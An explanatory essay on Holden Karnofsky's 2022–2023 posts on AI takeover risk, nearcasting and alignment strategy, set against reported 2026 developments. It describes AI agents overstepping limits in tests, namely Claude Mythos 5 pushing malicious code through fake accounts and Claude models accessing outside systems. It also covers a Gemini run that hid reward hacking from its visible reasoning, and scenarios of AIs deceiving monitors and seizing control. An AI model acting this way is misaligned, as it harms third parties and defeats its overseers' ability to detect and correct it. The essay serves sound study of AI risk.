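# Holden Karnofsky's writing on AI risk and strategy, 2022–2023

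## The posts, their background and the method of nearcasting

Holden Karnofsky is a philanthropist and blogger. Between June 2022 and early 2023 he published posts on the danger that advanced AI could take control of the world from humans, and on what people could do about it. At the time he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a funder that had made a $30 million grant to OpenAI, as discussed in the January 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He had earlier co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities backed by good evidence. Most of the posts appeared on his blog, Cold Takes, and the more technical ones on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for people who study how to make AI pursue the aims its developers intend.

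The posts build on a series Karnofsky wrote in 2021. In Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, he summarises its thesis that the 21st century could be the most important ever for humanity, because AI could speed up science and technology enough to bring a deeply unfamiliar future within decades. The argument is partly economic. For most of history, more resources fed more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. This loop stopped a couple of hundred years ago, when extra wealth began to make people richer instead of increasing the population. AI that could do the work of researchers would restart it, since the new wealth could pay for more AI.

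In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky gave the name PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) to an AI system, or collection of systems, that can do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA is one form of transformative AI, which he defines as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future", as the Industrial and Agricultural Revolutions did. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

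Karnofsky closed the series with *Call to Vigilance*, which told readers to take whatever steps seemed good on any view and to get into a position to act later, rather than rush into doing something and then move on. He could not tell whether most of the larger choices, such as starting an AI company, would help or harm.

### Caution and competition

The difficulty came from two ways of seeing the problem, which he had set out a day earlier in the Cold Takes post *How to make the best of the most important century?* In the caution frame, the worst outcomes come from haste. Developers might rush out misaligned AI, which pursues aims they did not intend, or rival powers might race to exploit new technology and end up at war or under a permanent dictatorship. In the competition frame, the main concern is which government or company develops powerful AI first, because it will make the decisions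 that follow. In a January 2023 Cold Takes post, he summarized the two frames as "will we screw things up and all lose?" and "will the right or the wrong people build powerful AI first?"

The two frames lead to opposite recommendations. Someone worried about haste wants less money going into AI research and warmer relations between the great powers, while someone worried about the wrong winner may want a favoured country or company to speed up. Karnofsky took both worries seriously, but he expected people to overrate competition. He thought that people enjoy helping the good guys beat the bad guys and are too sure who the good guys are. He also thought that speeding up a favoured project is more lucrative and exciting than restraint, and that misaligned AI sounds like science fiction.

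Much depends on how hard it is to align AI, and he found no agreement on this. In an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5%, others put it above 95%, and the rest fell almost everywhere in between. The frames can also overlap, since a cautious person might want one country to hurry now to build a lead that it can later use for safety. The idea that a developer can use a lead this way became central to the later posts.

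Those posts, with dates for the blog entries from Cold Takes, ran as follows:

- 9 June 2022: *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*
- 25 August: *AI strategy nearcasting*
- 29 August: *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*
- 29 November: *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*
- 8 December: *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*
- 15 December: *High-level hopes for AI alignment*
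- 22 December: *Racing through a minefield*, on what a developer close to very powerful AI should do when haste and delay are both dangerous
- 5 January 2023: *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*
- 13 January: *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*
- 25 January: *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*
- 10 February: *Jobs that can help with the most important century*
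- 20 February: *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century*
- 24 February: *How major governments can help with the most important century*
- 28 February: *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*

He wrote further technical posts for the forums, including one on how humanity might avoid takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grew.

### Nearcasting

To get past the deadlock, Karnofsky (2022), in *AI strategy nearcasting*, proposed answering the strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's. This narrowed the problem, because it is hard to say what would help with a technology that may arrive at some unknown point decades away. He took the name from election "nowcasts", in which the site FiveThirtyEight estimated who would win if the vote were held that day, an easier task than predicting the result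 months ahead.

Karnofsky claimed three benefits for nearcasting, all speculative. A nearcast gives a starting point, because once people know what would help if the technology came soon, they can ask how a later arrival would change the answer. It also directs attention to the cases where preparation matters most, since an early arrival would leave the least time to react and take most of the world by surprise. Finally, people might learn something by repeating the exercise every few years and seeing how their conclusions change as the world does. He thought this feedback loop was better than most available, though not good.

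One commenter objected to the name because nowcasting grew out of fields with a record of successful forecasts and decent feedback, and nearcasting has neither. This is a fair complaint about the word, and Karnofsky's own main reservation about the method is similar. People are arguably bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and most of the impressive knowledge humans have comes from observation and experiment. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects afterwards, but he still thought the work worth doing, partly because he doubted the evidence that people are so bad at such reasoning. In a June 2022 piece, he had looked at the predictions of a few famous science fiction writers. In his guide to the AI posts on Cold Takes, he describes those predictions as not great but not bad enough to give up on futurism, and acknowledges that the piece drew some good criticisms.

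### The Magma scenario

The nearcast follows an imaginary company called Magma. Karnofsky borrowed Magma from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had described how ordinary training methods could lead to an AI takeover. The scenario is based on five assumptions.

Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can build something like PASTA soon, perhaps within a year, and have not already done so by accident. They train their models by "human feedback on diverse tasks", which roughly means giving a model a thumbs up or thumbs down on a very wide range of work until it reliably earns approval. Nobody knows much about what goes on inside the models. Magma can hold back a system for 6 to 24 months for safety without a competitor deploying a similar, less safe one in the meantime, either because it is well ahead or because its closest rivals are about as careful. The world is otherwise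 little changed. AI has many new commercial uses, but it has not fully automated science, the economy is not growing by more than 30% a year, and no one can use AI to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

Together, the first and last of these mean that the world goes from roughly normal to radically different in a very short time. Karnofsky acknowledged this and said he expected the real transition to be slower, though still much faster than most people imagine. He kept the sudden version because one momentous decision is easier to think through than a long series of small ones, and because an early arrival of transformative AI probably goes with a fast transition. In January 2023 he gave the same reasoning in plainer form on Cold Takes, where he remarked that transformative AI within ten years did not seem out of the question.

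### A reply from the forum

The fullest response came from Eli and Charlotte, two writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, who answered the second nearcasting post, *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022). That post goes through the methods Magma might use to make its AI safe. Eli and Charlotte shared Karnofsky's framework but thought several of the methods weaker than he did.

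Their main dispute concerns deception. Karnofsky had suggested that even a small rise in the odds of catching an AI in a lie could make lying much less worthwhile, especially if Magma gives the harshest penalties for the kinds of lie that are hardest to spot. Eli and Charlotte replied that the supervisor must also know how often it misses each kind of lie, and must almost never punish honest work by mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that honest work earns an AI 1 point, an undetected lie earns 2, and the supervisor catches 5% of lies. With no false alarms, any penalty above 18 points makes honesty score higher on average. If the supervisor also wrongly punishes 4% of honest work, the penalty has to exceed 94 points, and at that level honest work loses the AI nearly 3 points on average, so it would do better to do nothing. Eli and Charlotte added that all this assumes the AI cares about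 the reward, and training may not produce such an AI.

They were also less hopeful about having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge. The theory behind debate assumes a judge who reasons perfectly, and in experiments a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that was very hard to find. Eli also doubted that rewarding an AI for plans a human approves of, instead of for results, would help much, because a capable system could learn to write plans that merely look good. Breaking the work into steps small enough to check might reduce the AI's ability too much. He suggested that a million chess players rated 1500 could not combine to beat one rated 2800.

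They pushed Karnofsky further toward caution on strategy. Suppose one company has a 10% chance of building a well-aligned AI and a less careful rival has a 4% chance. After testing its system, the first company will more often than not conclude that the chance its AI is well aligned is below 4%, and it should then prefer that the rival go ahead. They therefore wanted the leading companies to agree in advance to deploy whichever AI turned out best aligned, regardless of who built it. That seems right, though it could require a company that had won the race to give up its lead and let a rival deploy instead.

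Eli put the chance that Magma avoids an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 25%, and Charlotte put it at 56%. They also gave ranges of 10–50% and 42–78%, respectively, for where their estimates might settle after months of full-time thought. Eli guessed that Karnofsky's estimate was roughly 50%. He reached his own by adding up routes to success, the largest of which, at 10 points, was theoretical insights that nobody has foreseen. Charlotte gave real weight to the possibility that AI turns out to follow its users' intentions without much special effort. Their reasons are more useful than the totals, which are guesses and differ by 31 points even though the two wrote the same analysis.

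### The assumptions in late 2026

Magma's leaders were supposed to know how close transformative AI was, but four years later informed people looking at the same models still disagree about whether it is visibly close. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the automated research intern he had wanted, according to the newsletter Latent Space. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, and OpenAI credits it on its *GPT-6 Astra* page with helping to solve long-open mathematical problems. The research group Epoch AI, however, gave six models 11 tasks from its own daily work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that AI could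 not yet automate Epoch. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found in November that newer models still fell short of the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Eleven tasks at one organisation is a small test, but PASTA has to cover the whole chain of research work, and mathematics is only one part of it.

The training assumption has broadly held. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as the product of pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work, and reinforcement learning is the trial and error Karnofsky had in mind. Human feedback matters less than it did, because developers now also train models on mathematics and code that a program can mark. Models remain largely opaque, but many write out reasoning before they answer, which Karnofsky did not include in his scenario. Supervisors can read this reasoning, though they cannot always trust it.

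The world has stayed recognisable, and the global economy is growing far more slowly than 30% a year. But the sudden transition seems to fit less well than the alternative Karnofsky set aside, in which a company decides for the twentieth time in a year whether to release a system slightly more capable and more dangerous than the last. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months after GPT-6 Astra, and it scored 5 points higher on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

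The assumption that a leading company could delay releasing a model without losing its lead has held up worst. In November 2026, about a week after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Epoch AI found it roughly level with GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's index of general capability. Leads were already small. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put the top three models at 166, 164 and 162, and by late October an Anthropic model shared first place with OpenAI's, with Google close behind. The order also depends on the test. Artificial Analysis ranks Fable 5.2 first, while Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 professional tasks. Companies may have stronger models they have not released, so public scores can't establish who is ahead. But a company that held back a finished model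 for six months could hardly count on still being ahead.

That rules out a big lead, one of Karnofsky's two routes to a delay. In the other, the closest rivals are equally careful and wait too. Mantell and Stewart report that in cybersecurity the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, matches the top closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. If that gap holds more generally, even a perfect agreement among the leading companies would gain only about six months, the low end of Karnofsky's range. Eli and Charlotte had suggested in 2022 that the whole range might be unlikely, because companies would either cooperate and have more than two years, or compete and spy on each other and have less than six months. By 2025 *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a later plan for the same imaginary company, placed Magma only within a few months of the frontier. Eli gave his 25% on the assumption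 that the company was fairly careful and had at least six months, and wrote that he might be significantly more pessimistic otherwise.

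## How AI no smarter than people could take control

Holding back a finished model makes sense only if releasing a misaligned one could be an irreversible mistake. Karnofsky had argued that it could be in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in June 2022. By defeat he meant AI systems killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He set aside why they would try and considered only whether they would win.

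In the better-known argument, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI vastly more intelligent than any person. Such an AI might redesign itself, out-plan its opponents, manipulate people and invent weapons that no army could match. Some readers doubt that extra intelligence would bring so much power. Karnofsky did not dismiss Bostrom's argument, but Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, quote him as believing that the entire case for extreme concern works even if AI never becomes smarter than a human. AIs would only need to match the most capable people and outnumber them.

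His argument has four premises:

- AI can do any job that a person can do remotely from a computer.
- Training such an AI takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so whoever trains one can run a great many.
- The copies act together against humans.
- Humans cannot reliably switch them off.

Karnofsky compared the result to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. He thought anyone who would worry about those people should worry about the AIs too.

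### Counting the copies

By Karnofsky's figures, the computing power used to train a human-level AI could then run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That number is roughly 6% of the world's 5 billion people of working age. He took his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computing a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. He supposed that the AI arrives around 2036, takes 10³⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers) to train and uses 10¹⁴ FLOP per second when running. The computing used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

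He treated this figure as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and they could research ways to run AI more cheaply. Either would allow more copies. The figure also understates the labor available, because a copy running day and night works about as many hours as four full-time employees. One reader asked what would happen if the developer had spent nearly its whole budget on training. Karnofsky answered that a company able to fund a speculative project could probably raise the same amount again once the project had worked, and that computing would keep getting cheaper.

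The number is sensitive to how much computing it takes to run a copy. Many current models write out their reasoning, which takes extra computing. If this meant that each copy needed ten times as much, the same calculation would give about 30 million copies, or 0.6% of the working-age population. A population that size would no longer rival humanity on its own, though it would still be about 15 times the staff of the world's largest employer. Karnofsky had assumed that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing in Cotra's central estimate. He noted that her central figures for training were also higher than his, so using her figures throughout would have produced more copies.

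Data on GPT-5 allow a rough check of Karnofsky's guess about the computing power needed to run such an AI. According to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on a software task that takes a person an hour. Each token took perhaps 100 to 600 billion FLOP. That works out to between 3 × 10¹² and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for each second of human work. Karnofsky's guess is near the top of this range, so the model's lengthy reasoning did not make his guess too low, at least for tasks the model could do.

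His training figure, 10³⁰ FLOP, was much further from anything that existed. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's hardware for serving users performed about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. At that rate, reaching 10³⁰ would take more than 270 years. The same hardware could do the work of about 7 million people on tasks within the models' ability, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The range is wide because nobody knows how many tokens equal a day of human work. Dividing the hardware's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's gives only about 100,000 workers.

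The hardware has grown quickly since then. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents the world's new AI chips could run, based on projected 2025–2027 shipments of the memory those chips need. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind today's coding assistants. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the result at 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents for the most capable models, or about 11% to 57% of Karnofsky's 300 million. With a cheaper Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figure rises to about 1.9 billion. These totals cover new chips worldwide, while Karnofsky was considering one developer. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projects that by the end of 2027 the leading company will be able to run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing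 power.

Efficiency is also improving, as Karnofsky expected. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could run nearly twice as many agents.

Human-level AI would therefore probably be numerous soon after it arrived, as the argument assumes, but its abilities are less certain. Agents still fall short of an ordinary employee's standard at Epoch, so they are not yet the remote workers Karnofsky described, however many of them the chips can run. Epoch AI also argued in July 2026 that even millions of automated researchers might be slowed by the difficulty of dividing up their work, coordinating it and combining the results. On the other hand, AI could matter well before it rivals humanity in numbers. The 2024 post *Counting AGIs* estimates that between thousands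 and tens of thousands of human researchers are behind recent AI progress. A similar number of human-level AI workers could speed that research up substantially, though the post also lists reasons why a runaway acceleration might not follow, such as a plateau near human ability.

### Could people stop them?

Karnofsky argued in an appendix that a large, coordinated population of AIs could probably secure itself against shutdown, though he agreed that people's ability to unplug the servers would make a takeover harder. He also did not think AIs' lack of bodies mattered much, since they could work through people and remotely operated machines.

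Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system could overpower the rest. Karnofsky answered that a balance of power among the owners does not help if the AIs side with one another against all of them. This depends on the copies acting together, which he had assumed for the sake of argument. One reader asked why AIs with even slightly different goals would cooperate, and whether humans could take advantage of their rivalry. He replied that there was no clear answer, but that AIs from very similar development processes might well have more in common with each other than with people. Another reader pointed out that a takeover would need something like a central strategist with an accurate, constantly updated picture of the world. That seems right, and it makes the argument weaker than the number of AIs would suggest, because if coordination is a bottleneck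 for millions of AIs doing research, it should also be one for millions of AIs trying to take control.

Karnofsky expected some warning signs but doubted they would be enough. He said that in civil wars and revolutions, people quickly go from not fighting to fighting once they see a chance of success. A reader answered that civil wars divide people whose interests conflict, whereas almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover and would have reason to unite against it. The reader admitted that humanity's record of uniting against global problems is far from flawless.

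Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the whole picture in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organizations and laws adapt slowly even when the technology advances quickly. They also distinguish capability from power. An AI may be able to run a company or a weapons system without being allowed to, and it would have to prove reliable in less important work long before anyone gave it consequential decisions. In their view, people can control AI with ordinary safety engineering, such as monitoring, fail-safes and giving each system only the access it needs, even if nobody can guarantee that the AI has good aims.

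So far the evidence on adoption is mixed. In a survey of 1,106 employed US adults that Epoch AI published in August 2026, one in five said AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor. That is fast for a new technology, but far from AI running the economy. Li and Bye also think demand may not keep up with the supply of agents. But Karnofsky thought slow adoption might be even more dangerous in some ways, because an AI that escaped control would have little competition for unused computing power. The sharper disagreement is over whether a record of good behavior in small tasks shows that an AI is safe to trust with large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's gradual process depends on that record, and Karnofsky's next scenario describes how it could mislead.

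### Stumbling into it

*How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on Cold Takes in January 2023, tells a story in which companies test their systems and respond to every problem they find, but still lose control. Karnofsky called it his default picture of what happens if people pay little attention to the risks, though he did not expect the details to come true.

The scenario begins a few years before transformative AI, when companies use language models to answer customers. The models sometimes invent facts, give dangerous advice or insult people. The companies set up situations that provoke this behavior and train the models out of it, and the problems become much rarer. Some people conclude that the market has taken care of safety, since nobody can sell a product that misbehaves.

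Later, AIs contribute about as much to many research teams as a top human scientist would. They improve AI algorithms, design better chips, and help with safety research, though safety research gets much less money and attention. Companies start to give them open-ended instructions, such as to find a profitable trading strategy, and reward whatever appears to work. Now the failures are more serious. Some AIs fake data to make their new algorithms look better than the old ones, and people use the algorithms for a while before they notice. Others break into bank accounts to meet a financial target, or manipulate the people training them into giving good ratings.

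The companies respond as they did before, and the incidents again become rarer. But this time the training has taught the AIs to avoid getting caught. An AI that used to steal whenever it could now steals only when it expects that no one will ever find out, or waits for a chance to join other AIs in taking control permanently.

Karnofsky then imagines an argument between two people at an AI company, A and B. A wants to build a model ten times as large as the best so far, but B fears a disaster. A points to a chart on which incidents fall as models get more powerful, and extends the line to zero. B objects that the chart would look the same if smarter AIs were only hiding their behavior better, and adds that after a week of studying one AI that stole money, the company's own specialists could not explain why it did so. A asks for evidence that the AIs are dangerous, while B thinks the company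 should have evidence that they are safe before it continues. B then suggests government regulation, tighter security and finally just a larger budget for safety research. A rejects each because competitors or other countries would get ahead.

The scene is persuasive because A is neither a fool nor a villain. Each refusal makes some sense for a company that expects its rivals to carry on regardless. Many companies have versions of the same argument, and A's side usually wins.

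AIs then spread through finance, politics and the armed forces, and other AIs build many of them. The warning signs become much harder to dismiss. Researchers who examine the internal workings of AIs find hints that many seek power whenever they can get away with it, but other experts dispute this interpretation. AIs at a bank help outside AIs to rob it. A new party for AI rights takes over a small country, and many suspect that AIs bribed or manipulated its members. People around the world call for a halt, but by the time anyone has understood one incident, developers have replaced the AI behind it with a better one. Eventually AIs make all the important decisions. Humans may die out or live on under AI control. In the 2023 interview, Karnofsky said he had tried and failed to understand why some researchers were sure that everyone would die, since leaving people a decent life on Earth might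 require very little of the AIs.

He also thought misalignment might turn out to be almost no problem, and described his own argument for expecting it as far from conclusive. Training AIs through human approval might produce systems that do what people would want if they knew everything the AI knows. Even then, he saw several routes to disaster. An authoritarian government could build or steal the leading system, gain technology effectively centuries ahead of everyone else's and keep its ruler in power indefinitely. Companies could sell AI to anyone who wanted it, and customers could use it to flood the world with propaganda or develop weapons that no one can defend against. Scientists might rush to create digital people and leave them the property of whoever made them. Wiblin and Harris report that he still ranked misalignment first among the risks, but would work on AI full time even if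 he knew it would do exactly what people asked. The January post ends with four remedies: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a careful leading company and strong security.

### Would hard limits prevent it?

One reader objected to the story's faked research, arguing that the company could have programmed its system to make faking impossible. One component would write the new algorithm, an ordinary program would test it, and only the measured results would go into the report. A trading system could likewise predict prices and pass its predictions to a separate program that places the orders, so nobody would have a reason to give the system the ability to hack.

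A second reader doubted that companies would keep building such narrow systems, because people were already using ChatGPT as a programmer, a therapist and a storyteller, though each needed only a fraction of its abilities. Karnofsky agreed that hard limits offered some hope, but said it would always be simpler to tell a general AI what you want, give it a terminal and a browser, and let it work. He said companies would add checks while AIs were unreliable, because the results would be poor without them. Once AIs improved, the checks would slow the work down and seem to prevent nothing, so he expected companies to be constantly tempted to skip them.

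The first reader replied that failures would still be easy to see. Crashed cars and broken websites attract attention, a simple log could show where an AI got its money, and fear of lawsuits would make companies careful. Karnofsky answered with the examples of programmers who leave hidden faults in a company's code and officials who plot coups while appearing loyal. The reader thought a hidden plot was very different from a hidden bug because a plot requires situational awareness, meaning that an AI understands that people are judging it and what they would do if they knew more. The reader did not think training on human feedback would produce this awareness by accident. Karnofsky thought it would develop as developers trained AIs for more ambitious work, because it would be useful for that work.

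Karnofsky has so far been right about the kind of product people would choose. The agents that Li and Bye count are general models working in continuous sessions, not the separate components the reader had in mind. The other points in the exchange are easier to judge against what happened in 2026.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge. It had connected them to the open internet and turned off some safety filters to see what they could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found in October that no real-world harm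 had resulted, but called the incident serious.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation. They found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies had similar problems to a lesser degree. So models now reason, though badly, about whether they are in a test. This is at least part of the situational awareness that Karnofsky's critic did not expect, but nothing in these findings amounts to a patient plan.

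Anthropic found other cases in its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) adds milder cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around restrictions on data, with minimal effect on the outside world.

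As in the middle of Karnofsky's story, the models in these events used deception and break-ins to complete a task. But the agents in the cybersecurity tests had the much smaller aim of finishing an exercise, whereas the AIs in the story come to seek money and power for ends of their own. The people in charge also behaved better than A did. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, and both organizations investigated and published what they found.

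The evidence on the argument about hard limits is mixed. A working barrier between the models and the internet would have prevented the harm, as Karnofsky's critic would expect. But AISI had removed the barrier on purpose, and a mistake had caused it to fail in Anthropic's tests. Keeping logs did not guarantee that incidents would be found quickly either. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January that the company found only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

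The falling chart that reassured A has no clear counterpart. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, so the misbehavior was at least still visible. Newer Claude models, by contrast, did better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Better training may have made the models safer, or they may have become better at recognizing a test. A and B disagreed about nearly the same question.

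## Why safety tests may mislead, and three hopes for alignment

The dispute over the newer Claude models is an example of a problem Karnofsky described at the end of 2022. An AI with aims its developers did not intend would have good reason to behave well while they were watching, so its good behavior in a test would be weak evidence that it was safe.

### How training could produce unintended aims

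In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* Karnofsky, following Ajeya Cotra, explained where such aims might come from. Developers train a modern AI rather than writing out its behavior line by line. They start with an artificial neural network, a web of adjustable connections whose first attempts at a task are more or less random. They score each attempt and adjust the connections to make whatever worked more likely. After enough rounds the network is good at the task, but developers see only a vast set of numbers inside it and mostly cannot tell from them why it does what it does.

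Karnofsky used "aim" to mean that an AI calculates which actions lead to a particular outcome and picks them, as a chess program does with checkmate. He expected ambitious trial-and-error training to produce AIs that plan toward states of the world in this way. These would probably not be quite the states developers wanted, because the scoring used in training is inaccurate. For example, when people are wrong about a question, they reward the AI for agreeing with them and penalize it for the correct answer, which trains it to tell people what they want to hear. Since almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, even an odd, harmless-sounding aim could bring the AI into conflict with humans.

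The step from training to ambitious planning is the least certain. Karnofsky wrote a few months later that it was still an open question whether capable AIs would naturally form ambitious goals.

### Four problems with a good test result

Cotra compares the tester to an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child must hire someone to run the company and act as a parent, based on an interview or a work trial, without résumés or references. Some applicants are saints who want to help, some are sycophants who want to please the child in the short run, and some are schemers after the money. If the child asks how they would handle the company losing money, all three kinds can give the same sensible answer, and the child has no way to tell them apart.

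Karnofsky broke this difficulty into four problems, which he summarized in Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, published in December 2022:

- The Lance Armstrong problem: is the AI actually safe, or is it good at hiding its dangerous actions? Armstrong, the cyclist, seemed unusually clean while he was running a sophisticated doping operation.
- The King Lear problem: the AI behaves well while humans are in control, but will it do so once AIs are? Lear had to judge his daughters before he gave them his kingdom.
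- The lab mice problem: today's AIs are less capable than people and are safe, but what about later ones with more human-like abilities? Nobody can study deception in a system too simple to deceive.
- The first contact problem: if human-like AIs turn out to be safe, what happens when AIs become far more capable than humans? Nothing in history offers a guide.

A better interview might expose clumsy schemers, but it would not catch an applicant who stays honest until he controls the bank accounts. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, made a similar point in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). In his example, people who are considering making Bob dictator of a country might first make him pretend dictator of a town and watch how he behaves. But the townspeople can still beat him up or refuse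 him the job, so he never faces the choice he would have with an army behind him. Soares allowed that a good theory of how an AI thinks might let researchers simulate that choice convincingly, but they would then be relying on a new theory to be right the first time it mattered.

The lab mice problem has eased since 2022 because incidents such as the one with Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026 give researchers real deception to study.

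### Hidden shortcuts in a Google training run

The best recent evidence on the Lance Armstrong problem comes from a training run in which Google accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to a model's written reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026) described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts that score well without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run, after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause.

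If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, the number taken without mention in the model's reasoning roughly quadrupled. Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement while its behavior got worse. Karnofsky had expected this from training against whatever overseers can see, and the apparent improvement resembles the reassuring chart in his story of companies stumbling into catastrophe.

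The result still falls short of Karnofsky's Lance Armstrong problem. The training run was small, and Google did not release the resulting model. The penalty may have only taught the model to avoid certain words in its reasoning, without giving it any aim to conceal. Google could also find the shortcuts the model left out of its reasoning by checking its solutions, whereas the kind of system Karnofsky feared would evade that check too.

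### Digital neuroscience

Karnofsky's first hope was that people could read an AI's aims directly from its internal workings instead of inferring them from its behavior. In Cotra's analogy, this would be like the child being able to read minds. Karnofsky called this approach digital neuroscience, though researchers call it interpretability.

He distinguished several degrees of success. With "basic mind-reading", people could tell whether an AI's internal beliefs contradicted its statements or whether it was pursuing some strange goal, which would at least give early warning. More advanced methods would let them follow its reasoning in detail, see how a bad aim had arisen and adjust the system until it was gone, or even edit the network directly. In 2022 researchers could decode only parts of AI systems, or the whole of very small and deliberately simple ones.

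The work could fail if networks grow and change faster than anyone learns to read them, or if AIs learn to manipulate their own internals. Developers who penalized every suspicious reading would then be selecting for AIs whose internals only looked safe. Karnofsky thought such manipulation would be much harder for an AI than ordinary lying. But Google's accident is a reason to take the risk seriously, since a penalty on written reasoning made that reasoning a worse guide to behavior, and a penalty on internal readings might make those less reliable too.

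Karnofsky put the odds of basic mind-reading at around 50/50 if transformative AI was less than a decade away. With several decades, he expected at least that much and thought the more ambitious goals were less likely but possible. He disclosed that his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president of Anthropic, which employs prominent researchers in the field.

Soares expected interpretability to cause trouble even where it worked. He thought the inside of a large model would turn out to be a tangle of coincidences and hacks. Researchers who untangled it would learn how to make the model more capable before they learned how to aim it, and someone would use that knowledge. One commenter replied that the Wright brothers solved the problem of steering only once their gliders flew well enough for them to work on it. If AI is like that, nobody can finish the safety work before building the capable system.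 But a glider crash does not endanger everyone else, so the comparison does not answer that part of Soares's argument.

Four years on, supervisors still rely heavily on what a model does and what it writes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. This leaves Karnofsky's 50/50 estimate unresolved, but developers cannot yet depend on basic mind-reading.

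### Limited AI

A second possibility was to build AIs that are useful but lack the sort of aims that lead to trouble. Karnofsky compared two instructions for a programming AI: write the code that a particular human would write, or write whatever code achieves a goal, including code no human would think of. The second allows anything that works, so the first leaves much less room for unpleasant surprises.

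Developers could also limit an AI in other ways. An AI that cared only about the next few hours would gain nothing by behaving well now in order to take power later. A narrow AI might help with alignment research but not understand people well enough to manipulate them. An unambitious one might have strange aims that were easily satisfied. Several limited AIs could work as a team. For example, a slow AI might consider hundreds of possibilities for each line of code, and a fast one might learn to imitate its choices. Karnofsky noted that such a team could be much more powerful than its individual members and, depending on the details, more dangerous.

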